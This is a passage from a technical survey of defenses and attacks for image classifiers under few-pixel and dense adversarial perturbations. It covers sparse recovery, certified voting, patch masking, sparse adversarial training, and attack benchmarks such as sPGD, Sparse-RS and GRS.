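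Gupta and colleagues nevertheless repeated the suggestion in 2021 for their bandit defense, where it has even less effect. Their CoSaMP step returns the same coefficients whatever starting vector the defender supplies. Each of their basis pursuit problems has a single solution, which doesn't depend on the starting vector either. The only randomness is in the choice among four similar methods.

They also argued that their defense doesn't hide gradients. As evidence, they compared a one-step attack with an iterative one on 15 images, and showed that attacks of unlimited size always succeed. But they built their attacks against the network without the recovery step. The results show that the network has usable gradients, which nobody had questioned, but they don't test the full defense.

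### Differentiating basis pursuit

Basis pursuit seems harder to attack than IHT because its output is the solution of an optimization problem, with no short list of steps to differentiate. Dhaliwal and Hambrook, who chose basis pursuit for ℓ0 attacks in the final version of their defense, stress that their recovery guarantees hold however the attacker produces the corruption. They are right, but the guarantees limit only the recovery error, as in the 2018 theorem.

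The solution does have derivatives almost everywhere, and they are easy to write down. For any given limit η on the misfit, basis pursuit has the same solution as the problem of minimizing

‖v‖₁ + (1/2λ)·‖y − Mv‖²

for a suitable λ, where v is the stacked list of coefficients and corruption and M is the stacked matrix. Suppose the solution is nonzero at the positions in a set S, with signs s. Setting the derivative to zero at those positions gives

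v_S = (M_SᵀM_S)⁻¹(M_Sᵀy − λs),

where M_S contains the columns of M that belong to S. If λ is fixed and the set and the signs stay the same, v_S changes linearly with y, and the derivative is the matrix (M_SᵀM_S)⁻¹M_Sᵀ. If η is fixed instead, λ varies slightly with y, which adds one more term. The attacker can also avoid the formula by differentiating the steps of an iterative solver, as Tramèr and colleagues did with IHT.

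The same calculation shows how basis pursuit limits an attack. At each pixel, let d be the difference between the received image and the recovered wave picture. If d is smaller than λ, the algorithm assigns none of it to the corruption, and the pixel's influence on the waves is proportional to d. If d is larger than λ, the algorithm assigns the excess to the corruption, and the pixel's influence stays at λ. Brightening a changed pixel past that limit therefore has no further effect, and its gradient is zero.

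Even when each pixel's pull is capped, an attacker can choose pixels whose pulls add up on the same waves. The gradients at pixels below the limit help with this choice. Zero gradients at the other pixels could slow the search, but the attacker can start with small changes everywhere, as Carlini and Wagner's method does. The approach that broke IHT would probably also work against basis pursuit, perhaps with more computation.

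There appears to be no published adaptive test that would settle the question, but this absence is little evidence of how strong basis pursuit is. Tramèr and colleagues considered only defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences and tested just one when two relied on the same idea. Dhaliwal and Hambrook published their defense at a different conference, and its central idea is the same as that of the 2018 defense.

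### What remains of the theorem

The attack refutes the claim that the defended classifier is robust, but it doesn't contradict the recovery theorem. It changes about 15 pixels, which is far more than the theorem covers for MNIST and more than any algorithm could guarantee recovery from at k = 40.

Tramèr and colleagues also report only whether the final label was wrong, so we can't tell which part of the defense failed. Recovery may have failed, leaving the repaired image far from the clean one. Or the repaired image may have been close to the clean one but on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary, as the reviewer predicted. Measuring the distance between the repaired image and the compressed clean image for each successful attack would distinguish the two cases.

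How to improve the defense depends on whether the recovery or the network failed. If recovery failed, a better algorithm or a more accurate model of images might help. If the network failed on well-repaired images, the defender would need a network that gives the same label to every image within the recovery error. The theorem would give the distance over which the network must be stable. Bafna and colleagues trained their network on compressed images but didn't train it to be stable in this sense, and they had no proof that it was.

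### How many pixels change the digit

Tramèr and colleagues had another reason to doubt the results at 55 pixels. Changing about 25 pixels can make people read an MNIST digit as a different digit, and a classifier that keeps the original label is then wrong.

This figure comes from *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). To alter an image of an 8, for example, its method searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small shifts, rotations and changes of size. It then groups the pixels that differ into clusters and tries copying only some of the clusters into the 8. A generative network scores how convincing each result is as the new digit. Many of the differences are superficial, and leaving them out halves the number of changed pixels on average.

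The researchers showed the altered digits to 40 people, each of whom labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), the later version of the study, reports that at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 altered digits. These successful changes altered a median of 25 pixels and a mean of 25.9. The paper also lists 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which brings the total to 107 instead of 100. The 2019 text gives 48 relabelled images instead of 55, which makes the total 100. With either count, the method changed the label people gave to about half of the altered images.

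This limits how robust an MNIST classifier should be. Since the mean is close to the median, nearly all of the successful changes presumably fit within 55 pixels. A classifier whose labels matched people's on every altered image would therefore change its label for about half of the digits at that budget. An accuracy of 77.7% against every possible change to 55 pixels would mean that the classifier often failed to respond to strokes that people can easily see. The measurement by Bafna and colleagues can still be correct for the images they used, because JSMA doesn't try to draw a new digit, but it can't be taken as the accuracy against all attacks.

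The defended classifier does ignore such strokes. When Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested it on the altered digits that people had relabelled, it agreed with their labels on 38%. An undefended network agreed on 80%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 2019 version gives only 54% for its undefended network. On clean digits, both networks agreed with people 99% of the time.

Better recovery would make this problem worse. Suppose someone changes 25 pixels in an image of an 8 so that people read it as a 3. In the recovery problem, the 8 is the clean image and the 25 changed pixels are the corruption. A perfect algorithm would therefore return the 8, and the network would wrongly label the image an 8 instead of a 3.

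## Sparse models against attacks that change every pixel

Sparse recovery fails if the attacker may change every pixel slightly, because the corruption can then consist of the same waves as the image. In the 16-pixel image where every pixel is 4 and the flat coefficient is 16, an attacker who adds 0.5 to each pixel produces an even grey of 4.5, which is also a valid clean image. Iterative hard thresholding removes the same total brightness, 8, when the attacker adds it all to a single pixel.

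If the attacker may add any change of Euclidean length up to η, no recovery algorithm has a smaller worst-case error than returning the received image unchanged, which is never wrong by more than η. To see why, let x be a k-sparse image and p a picture of length η made of the same k waves. Then x + p and x − p are both k-sparse, and the attacker can turn either one into x. These two images are 2η apart, so whatever image the defender returns for x is at least η away from one of them.

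Sparsity can still limit the damage. Random noise spreads evenly over all n waves, so keeping 40 of 784 coefficients removes about 95% of its energy. An attacker who knows the defense can put all the change into the kept waves, but then has only k directions to choose from instead of n.

### Bounds on the recovery error

Dhaliwal and Hambrook use basis pursuit against attacks of Euclidean length at most η. A dense attack has no pixel-sparse part to separate, so they use F⁻¹ alone instead of the stacked matrix. For an exactly k-sparse image, they prove that the recovered coefficients are within 6η of the true ones, with no condition on k or n. This bound is weaker than the η bound for leaving the attacked image unchanged and the 2η bound for plain sparse projection.

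Their bound on the sum of the absolute errors, 4√k·η, is slightly more useful. For k = 40 and n = 784, it is about 25η, compared with 28η for the unchanged image. Sparse projection again has a better bound, 2√(2k)·η, or about 18η.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook use the Dantzig selector against attacks that change each pixel by at most ε. It finds the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values for which no coefficient of the misfit, the difference between the recovered and attacked images, exceeds a limit η₂. They also limit the misfit at each pixel. If that limit is ε, every recovered pixel is within 2ε of the clean one. They prove an error bound of 6√k·η₂.

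This guarantee is much weaker because η₂ must be at least as large as the attack's largest coefficient. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε in the pattern of one wave, that coefficient can reach √n·ε. For MNIST with ε = 0.15 and k = 40, the error bound is about 159, while even a completely white image has a length of only 28.

The experimental results were better than these bounds suggest. The table shows accuracy under attack, then after recovery. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, while the basic iterative method takes repeated gradient steps within a limit on how much each pixel can change.

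| Data | No attack | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | DeepFool ℓ2 | Basic iterative ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 0.9% → 92.4% | 1.1% → 90.7% | 4.9% → 74.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% | 5.4% → 78.3% | 5.5% → 76.4% | 5.3% → 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 8.7% → 72.3% | 7.7% → 71.6% | 7.4% → 49.4% |

The ℓ∞ results were probably lower because those attacks made larger changes, which are harder to undo. Changing every MNIST pixel by 0.15 gives a change with an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, while the Carlini–Wagner changes averaged 1.35 and usually end close to the decision boundary. The lower results don't show that the Dantzig selector is a worse algorithm, since without the pixel limit it shrinks every coefficient equally, just as basis pursuit does here.

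None of these attacks was adaptive. An adaptive attacker can differentiate through the shrinking step or concentrate the change in coefficients that are already large, so designing a change that survives the optimization may be easier than Dhaliwal and Hambrook suggested.

### The effect on the classifier's score

A recovery error matters only if it changes the label, so *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) measures how far a dense attack can move a classifier's score. The front end applies a sparse projection to each image and passes the result to a classifier trained on projected images.

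A linear classifier computes the score w·x, where w is a list of weights. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the strongest attack changes pixel i by ε in the direction of wᵢ's sign. This moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, which grows with the number of pixels, so invisible changes can add up to a large effect. If the attack doesn't alter which waves the front end keeps, only the part of the attack in those waves reaches the classifier. The classifier then acts as if its weights were Pw, where P projects onto the kept waves.

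Gopalakrishnan and colleagues assume that the weights are independent random numbers, as likely to be positive as negative. If the attacker ignores the front end, the front end cuts the attack's effect to about k/n of its original size. An attacker who knows the front end follows the signs of Pw instead. The remaining fraction is then at most about k/n times a power of log n, provided that each wave is concentrated on few pixels, which the theorem ensures by requiring the absolute values of a wave's entries to add up to at most a constant multiple of log n.

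DCT waves don't meet this condition, because their absolute values add up to nearly √n. For random weights, Pw is about √(k/n) times as long as w, and with DCT waves Pw is still spread over the whole image. The attack's effect therefore falls only to about √(k/n) of its original size. If the front end keeps 2% of the coefficients, the effect falls sevenfold instead of fiftyfold.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore recommend wavelets. Recovering an image from a few-pixel attack requires waves that spread over the whole image, so a defender who expects both kinds of attack can't satisfy both theorems with one basis. Even wavelets don't fully satisfy the dense-attack theorem, since the coarsest ones cover the whole image.

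The assumption of random weights is also generous, because a trained classifier may rely mostly on the waves that the front end keeps. If all its weight is on those waves, Pw equals w and projection gives no reduction.

The argument is less direct for neural networks. A network of ReLU units, which pass positive values and block negative ones, is linear as long as no unit switches between passing and blocking. A small attack step switches few units, so the linear analysis roughly applies to each step. An attacker can also try to switch many units at once.

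Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested adaptive attacks. An attack with ε = 0.1 reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s from 98.64% to 0.25%. With a front end that kept 2% of wavelet coefficients, accuracy was 98.37% against the same attack and 95.37% against one designed for the front end.

For all ten digits, they used a four-layer network, set ε = 0.2 and kept 3.5% of the coefficients. They tried three ways of passing gradients through the front end: treating it as the identity, using the projection onto the kept waves, and repeatedly updating which waves are kept. The most effective attack combined the third with projected gradient descent from 100 random starting points. It reduced accuracy to 61.04% with the defense and 5.12% without it. The defense lowered accuracy on clean images only from 99.31% to 98.97%.

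The measured protection depended heavily on the attack. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018), a short earlier paper on the same approach, reported 84.04% accuracy at a larger budget, ε = 0.25, but with simpler attacks and a different wavelet. Even 61.04% should therefore be read as an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

### Sparse components and exact certificates

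Principal component analysis (PCA) learns a basis from the training images by finding the directions, called components, in which they vary most. Each component usually involves every pixel. Sparse PCA looks for components that each involve only a few pixels, which makes them localized in the way the front-end theorem favours.

The components stay the same for every image, so an attacker can't change which ones the defender keeps. Let the columns of W be the components, and let a linear classifier with weights u and offset b compute the score u·(Wᵀx) + b. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the score moves by at most ε‖Wu‖₁. For two labels, separated by the sign of the score, this gives a certificate: the label can't change as long as

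ε < |score| / ‖Wu‖₁.

For attacks of limited Euclidean length, ‖Wu‖₂ replaces ‖Wu‖₁. With more than two labels, the same calculation applies to the difference between the winning score and each other score. The certificates are exact if pixels may take any value, because an attacker who follows the signs of Wu reaches the limit.

A component of length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an absolute sum of 28. If it is spread evenly over only 49 pixels, the sum is 7, so the same score gives a certificate four times as large. But the score may be smaller, because a sparse component captures less of the variation between images. Sparsity gives no direct advantage under the ℓ2 limit, since both components have length 1.

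No adaptive attack can break the certificate for a linear classifier. If a neural network follows the projection, a certificate needs a bound on how fast the network's output changes with the components, and such bounds are often loose. Without a certificate, the defender has to test the defense with attacks, which are easy to run because the projection is linear and has exact gradients.

### Discarding random frequencies

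In *Robust width*, Peck and Goossens (2024) tested a sparse recovery defense on ImageNet without retraining the classifiers. The defense discards a random subset of the image's Fourier coefficients, then searches for an image that agrees with the rest and is sparse in another basis, such as wavelets. The search repeatedly corrects the mismatch with the retained Fourier coefficients and shrinks the wavelet coefficients towards zero.

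Write Φ for the step that keeps the random frequencies, and ‖u‖♯ for the sum of the absolute values of u's wavelet coefficients. Φ has the robust width property with constants ρ and α if

‖Φu‖ ≤ α‖u‖ implies ‖u‖ < ρ‖u‖♯.

Φ may nearly erase an image only if that image needs many wavelets. Under this condition, the recovery error for an attack of length up to ε is at most 2ε/α + 4ρE, where E measures how far the clean image is from sparse. If this error is below τ, and no change shorter than τ alters the classifier's label, the attack doesn't change the defended classifier's label.

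The defense needs α > 2 to certify a larger attack than the classifier already withstands. Peck and Goossens acknowledge this, but establish the property for random Fourier frequencies only when α < 1/3. The first term of the error bound is then more than 6ε.

For images that are k-sparse in an orthonormal basis, α > 2 is impossible. Because Φ never lengthens an image, α > 2 would require the property to hold for every u. For a single wavelet, ‖u‖ and ‖u‖♯ are both 1, so ρ would have to be greater than 1, but the recovery theorem requires ρ ≤ 1/(4√k). The certificate therefore can't show any benefit from the defense in this case.

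The experiments are more encouraging. Peck and Goossens ran a randomized version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, against the whole defended system. When the attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255, a defended WideResNet-101 had an accuracy of 53.5% (± 5.8 points), compared with 70.5% on clean images. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison (one trained on attacked images) had 59.6% accuracy under attack. The choice of network mattered a lot, since a vision transformer with the same kind of defense had only 27.4%.

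These figures may overstate robustness. At 8/255, the defended WideResNet kept 58.0% accuracy against an attack that only queried it, but 37.0% against images designed to fool a different model. Transferred attacks like the second should usually do less damage than direct ones, so Peck and Goossens considered whether the defense was hiding useful gradients. They attributed the gap to the weakness of the query attack, and checked that adding the defense to adversarially trained networks didn't make transferred attacks more effective.

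Accuracy under transferred attacks was still 37.3% at 32/255, even though an attacker with a larger budget can always reuse a smaller change. The attack evidently made poor use of the extra budget, so this result is weak evidence about worst-case accuracy.

### A dictionary of attacks

One way around the impossibility result is to assume that the attacker uses only certain kinds of dense change. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, replace the identity matrix of the face recognition system with a dictionary of known attacks. They write the received image as

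y = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.

The columns of D_s are training images, grouped by class. The columns of D_a are attacks computed on training images, grouped by class and by type (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). To favor a representation of the input that uses few groups, the algorithm minimizes the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the groups' coefficient vectors. It then picks the class and the attack type that leave the smallest residuals.

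The argument for the attack dictionary relies on the local linearity of ReLU networks. Within a region where no ReLU switches on or off, the gradients for all images lie in a space with at most as many dimensions as there are classes. With enough training images from that region, their gradients can therefore be combined to give the gradient for a new image. This argument best supports the model for a single ℓ2 step, which follows the gradient. It is weaker for an ℓ∞ step, which uses only the gradient's signs, because the sign vector of a combination of gradients is generally not a linear combination of their sign vectors.

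Their theorem guarantees that the method identifies the correct class and attack type if two conditions hold, both measured by angle. The dictionary columns for that class and attack type must cover their own space densely enough, and all other columns must be far enough from that space. The guarantee applies only to attacks that the dictionary can represent.

On the Yale face images, the three types of attack reduced a network's accuracy to an average of 24.3%. The two dictionaries together identified 96.3% of the faces, compared with 70.3% for the image dictionary alone. They also identified the attack type in 55.7% of cases; guessing would be right in a third. On MNIST, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.7% to 82.8%, although accuracy on clean digits was only 94%.

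Thaker and colleagues report an improvement of about 15 points over adversarial training against several attack types at once. However, a network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks averaged 73.6% accuracy in their table, which reduces the lead to about 9 points. Against ℓ∞ attacks alone, that network had 90.3% accuracy and the dictionaries had 77.3%.

The comparison also favours the dictionaries because no attack took them into account. Thaker and colleagues tried three attack algorithms that were missing from D_a and still averaged 82.9% on MNIST, but these attacks also targeted the undefended network. An adaptive attacker could move the image towards training images of another class. D_s can represent that change directly, so the algorithm might treat it as part of the image.

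## Certified voting and training on few-pixel attacks

A proof about the repaired image doesn't guarantee that the network will label it correctly. Two other kinds of defense don't reconstruct the image. In certified voting, a network classifies many partial views of the image, and a counting argument bounds how many votes an attacker can change. In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images. This doesn't guarantee robustness, but the trained network needs only one pass per image, whereas voting can take thousands.

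### Voting on a few visible pixels

In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) described the defense of Bafna and colleagues as one supported by experiments but lacking a general proof of security. They instead proposed randomized ablation, which hides all but m randomly chosen pixels, classifies the remaining pixels with a network, repeats this with many random choices, and returns the most frequent label. They trained the network on images with m visible pixels.

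An attack can affect a view only if the view contains a changed pixel. A 16-pixel image with m = 2 has 120 possible pairs of visible pixels, and each pixel appears in 15 of them. Changing one pixel can therefore change at most 15 of the 120 votes. A label with 76 votes keeps at least 61, which is still a majority.

In general, write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. If the attacker changes t of n pixels, a random view contains at least one changed pixel with probability

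Δ = 1 − C(n − t, m)/C(n, m).

All other views are the same for the clean and the attacked image, so the network gives them the same labels. Each label's share of the vote therefore changes by at most Δ. If a label has more than ½ + Δ of the vote on the clean image, it also wins on every image that differs from it in at most t pixels.

For an MNIST digit with 45 visible pixels and 8 changed ones, the chance that a view misses all the changed pixels is

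(739/784) · (738/783) · … · (732/777) ≈ 0.62.

So Δ is about 0.38, and a label needs more than about 88% of the vote. The argument holds for any network and for changes of any strength, wherever they are in the image.

There are more than 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from 784, so Levine and Feizi estimated the shares by sampling. They used 1,000 views to find the leading label and another 10,000 to put a lower bound on its share. The bound, and therefore the certificate, holds with 95% confidence. The certificate applies to the exact vote over all possible views, which can differ from the sampled vote. The classifier abstains if the result is too close.

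Showing more pixels makes each view easier to classify but increases Δ. Once Δ reaches ½, even a unanimous vote gives no certificate. With 45 visible pixels, Δ reaches ½ at 12 changed pixels, so no digit can be certified against more than 11 changes. With 5 visible pixels, the limit is about 100, but accuracy drops to 32%.

The original results, for the settings with the best median certificates, were:

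| Images | Visible pixels | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, voting | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The median includes misclassified images as failures, which matters most for ImageNet. Among the ImageNet images that the vote classified correctly, the median certificate was 33 pixels, and the maximum possible with 1,000 visible pixels is 34. For at least half of these images, the correct class must therefore have received more than 98% of the vote.

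The network must also distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi encoded a brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0). A concurrent method replaced hidden pixels with random colours, so its network couldn't distinguish them from real ones. Its median certificates were only 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value of one pixel on ImageNet.

A certificate gives a lower bound on the number of pixels an attacker must change, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Levine and Feizi attacked the voting classifier on 275 digits, using a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. The attack changed a median of 31 pixels to cause an error or an abstention, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. The true median for the voting classifier therefore lies between the certified median of 8 and 31, and a stronger attack might well lower the upper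 figure.

### The label without the picture

With 40 waves, some pairs of 28 × 28 images become identical after four pixels are changed in each, so no recovery algorithm can always identify the original image after four changes, let alone eight. The vote can still certify a label for eight changes because it doesn't need to identify the original image. Two such images differ in at most eight pixels, so if one has a certificate for eight, the other receives the same label. If the two images should have different labels, the vote can't certify both correctly.

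The certificate therefore does not require images to be sparse in frequency. However, it applies to one image at a time, and whether the image has enough support is known only after the vote, whereas the recovery theorem covers every sufficiently sparse image in advance. The vote also does not produce a repaired image for other uses.

Randomized ablation can't handle a large sticker either. If the sticker covers a tenth of the photograph, a view with seven visible pixels is more likely than not to include part of it. The defense could therefore leave only six pixels visible, whatever the resolution, and six pixels contain almost no information about what a photograph shows.

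Later work on scattered changes has improved these numbers moderately. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, published in 2023, divides the pixels into fixed groups and trains a separate classifier on each. Each pixel is in only one group, so changing it can change only one vote. A changed vote can reduce the leader's margin over a rival by at most two, so a lead of more than 2t votes is safe against t changed pixels. This certificate requires no sampling. With 115 groups of about nine pixels each, and a run-off between the two leading labels, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 13 pixels, but accuracy was only 62.4%. With 25 groups, the median was 8 pixels at 78.6% accuracy, barely better than randomized ablation.

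Another option is to verify an ordinary network directly. Five changed pixels in a 784-pixel image can be chosen in about 2.4 trillion ways, too many to check one by one. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) bounds the network's output for many choices at once by using the smallest convex region that contains all the permitted images. In tests on small networks, with five changed pixels on Fashion-MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, its method was usually faster than an earlier verifier, CoVerD. The speed-up on Fashion-MNIST was often fourfold or more, although verifying one image still exceeded the time limit. Verification keeps the network's full accuracy because the network uses every pixel, but it has to be practical for that network.

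### Covering a sticker with a mask

Certificates can cover many more changed pixels if the pixels lie close together, because a single mask can hide them all. PatchCleanser, published by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal in 2022, uses a grid of overlapping square masks, placed so that wherever a patch of the expected size lies, at least one mask covers it completely. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. If they don't, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every other mask in turn. If the minority label stays the same with every added mask, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label does, it returns the majority label.

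An image is certified if the network labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let M be a mask that covers it. With M applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the network gives the correct label whichever second mask we add. If a different first mask produces a wrong label, adding M corrects it. PatchCleanser therefore finds the correct label when it is in the minority, and rejects every wrong label when the correct one is in the majority.

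*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, or about 1,000. PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean photographs was 83.9%, close to that of the undefended network. Randomized ablation had a median certified robustness of 16 pixels on ImageNet.

The masks must be larger than the patch, so on a traffic sign they can hide the central symbol. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* measured this on German road signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image and a 6 × 6 grid of masks. A certificate requires 666 correct predictions, 630 for pairs of masks and 36 for single masks. With a normally trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of the signs. With a smaller network, each of the four central masks raised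 the error rate to 50–59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs received a certificate.

The remedy is to train the network on signs covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre. This raised the certified share for ResNet-50 to 60.0%, while defended accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Against patches optimized for each sign, defended accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 74.6% after normal training. Those patches targeted the network without its defense, so the certified 60.0% is a safer measure of robustness than the 85.7%.

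*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher rate on ImageNet, 75.5% for a 2% patch. It applies only one mask at a time, which hides less of the picture, and arranges the masks so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. This works if every copy in which the patch is visible gets the same wrong label, because the correct label then appears exactly six times.

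But an attacker might do better by changing fewer votes. If the patch changes the votes of exactly six copies to the same wrong label and leaves the rest correct, the rule returns the wrong label. The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every patch position often enough, but they don't rule out such a vote. Without a further argument, the 75.5% should be read as a reported result rather than an established guarantee. The method may not save much computation either. The paper's formula gives 1,176 copies of each photograph for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks, more than the 666 for a 6 × 6 grid of pairs.

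The defender computes PatchCleanser's certificate from the clean image, but in practice has only the received image, which may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser can still return the right label, but the certificate check fails on any image whose patch fools the network, because the masked and unmasked predictions disagree. Randomized ablation doesn't have this problem because its argument is symmetric, so a certificate for the received image also covers the clean one.

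*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to such images. It first tests every pair of masks. If the label never changes, MRCert treats the image as clean, and certifies it if the label also stays the same under every set of three masks. If the label does change, MRCert looks for one mask that gives a label which no two further masks can change, and certifies that label if no three further masks can change it. On ImageNet, MRCert could certify 35.1% of photographs even after an attack with a patch 16 pixels wide. The guarantee assumes the image contains at most one patch.

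Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing a correct label. A detector can warn whenever any single mask changes the prediction, and the certificate then guarantees that an attack either fails or triggers the warning. The warning doesn't provide the correct label, so a car that receives it must still identify the sign. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that its detector could certify almost all the images that the network classified correctly, for patches covering about 2% of the image.

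### Training on few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training needs an attack fast enough to run on every batch of training images. Zhong and Liu built sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) for this. It stores a proposed colour and a score for every pixel, and applies the colours only at the t pixels with the highest scores. At each step, it moves the colours by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and updates the scores using their own gradient.

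Choosing the highest-scoring pixels has no useful derivative, because a small change in a score usually leaves the choice the same. sPGD therefore calculates the gradient as if each pixel's change were scaled smoothly by its score. One version of sPGD updates only the colours of the chosen pixels, while a second version updates the colours of all pixels so that any chosen later already have useful colours. If the choice stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new random scores.

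Zhong and Liu ran 20 steps of sPGD on each training batch. sAT trains networks directly on the attacked images, while sTRADES trains them on clean images and penalizes them for giving a different prediction on the attacked version. On CIFAR-10, both methods used a budget of 120 pixels in training and were tested with a budget of 20. The table compares these networks with the most robust network of each other type that Zhong and Liu tested.

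| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Dense ℓ∞ attacks | 84.6% | 6.7% |
| Dense ℓ2 attacks | 91.8% | 14.1% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 80.7% | 16.9% |
| An older few-pixel attack, PGD₀ | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

Training on dense attacks evidently gives little protection against few-pixel ones. On ImageNet-100, a 100-category version of ImageNet, sAT raised accuracy under 200-pixel attacks from 0% to 61.2%. On traffic signs enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, it raised accuracy under 600-pixel attacks from 0.3% to 85.4%.

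The 20 attack steps make this training slow. On ImageNet-100, sAT took 325 hours on one graphics processor. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried using one step instead. At first, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% for sAT and 31.0% for sTRADES. The sAT network had become robust to the one-step attack but not to stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

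In dense training, the usual cause of this failure is that the one-step attack changes pixels by the wrong amount. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling down the changes. In the network trained with a budget of 20 pixels, the scaled-down attack never reduced accuracy below 69%, although a stronger attack reduced it to 0%. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, so scaling the changes couldn't fix it.

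The choice of pixels also makes training unstable. A slight change in the network can make a completely different set of pixels the most damaging, which makes the training gradient jump. Zhong and colleagues prove a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the old and new attacks, which can be large because an attack can change each chosen pixel completely. They also measured a rougher training loss with a one-pixel budget than with the usual budgets for dense attacks.

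They smoothed the loss by replacing the fixed labels with softer ones based on the network's earlier predictions and by training on clean as well as attacked images. They also added random noise to the training images. The resulting network reached 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, compared with 61.7% after five and a half hours for the original sTRADES. However, its clean accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 89.8% for sTRADES. When they applied the same additions to 20-step training, robust accuracy rose to 65.5% and clean accuracy fell to 82.2%, so the loss of clean accuracy comes mainly from the additions rather than from single-step training.

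### How researchers measure robustness now

The robust accuracies above come from sparse-AutoAttack, Zhong and Liu's ensemble of three attacks. It runs both versions of sPGD and a gradient-free random search called Sparse-RS for 10,000 steps each, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Sparse-RS starts by setting t random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for others and keeps the swap only if the classifier's loss changes in the attacker's favour.

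Gradient-guided random search (GRS), from the November 2026 paper *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, combines the two approaches in a single attack. Like Sparse-RS, it holds t changed pixels and swaps a few at a time. The gradient influences the swap in three places:

- Pixels that the gradient ranks highly are more likely to enter, but the attack follows this ranking only loosely because its top is often wrong.
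- Pixels that seem to contribute little are more likely to leave. This ranking is often more reliable, so the attack follows it more closely.
- Each new pixel gets the extreme colour that the sign of the gradient favours.

GRS then runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the attack has improved. It doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap or run out of candidates.

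The tests covered 12 networks on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 5 to 20 pixels, and five on ImageNet, with budgets of 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of some of these networks after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Network | t | Better sPGD version | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
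| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ∞ attacks (Wang) | 20 | 8.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on ℓ2 attacks (Rebuffi) | 20 | 15.4% | 18.2% | 13.7% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

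In 17 of the 18 main comparisons, GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it, and in 8 it was significantly stronger. It also ran about four to five times as fast as the ensemble on CIFAR-10. But the ensemble still broke some images that GRS missed on sTRADES, where the two together left 56.3% of images unbroken, fewer than either did alone.

### When the gradient misleads

The sAT network correctly classifies only 35.2% of images under Sparse-RS, which chooses its pixels by random search. Testing with sPGD alone would make the network look very robust, because it still classifies 75.0% of images correctly under that attack.

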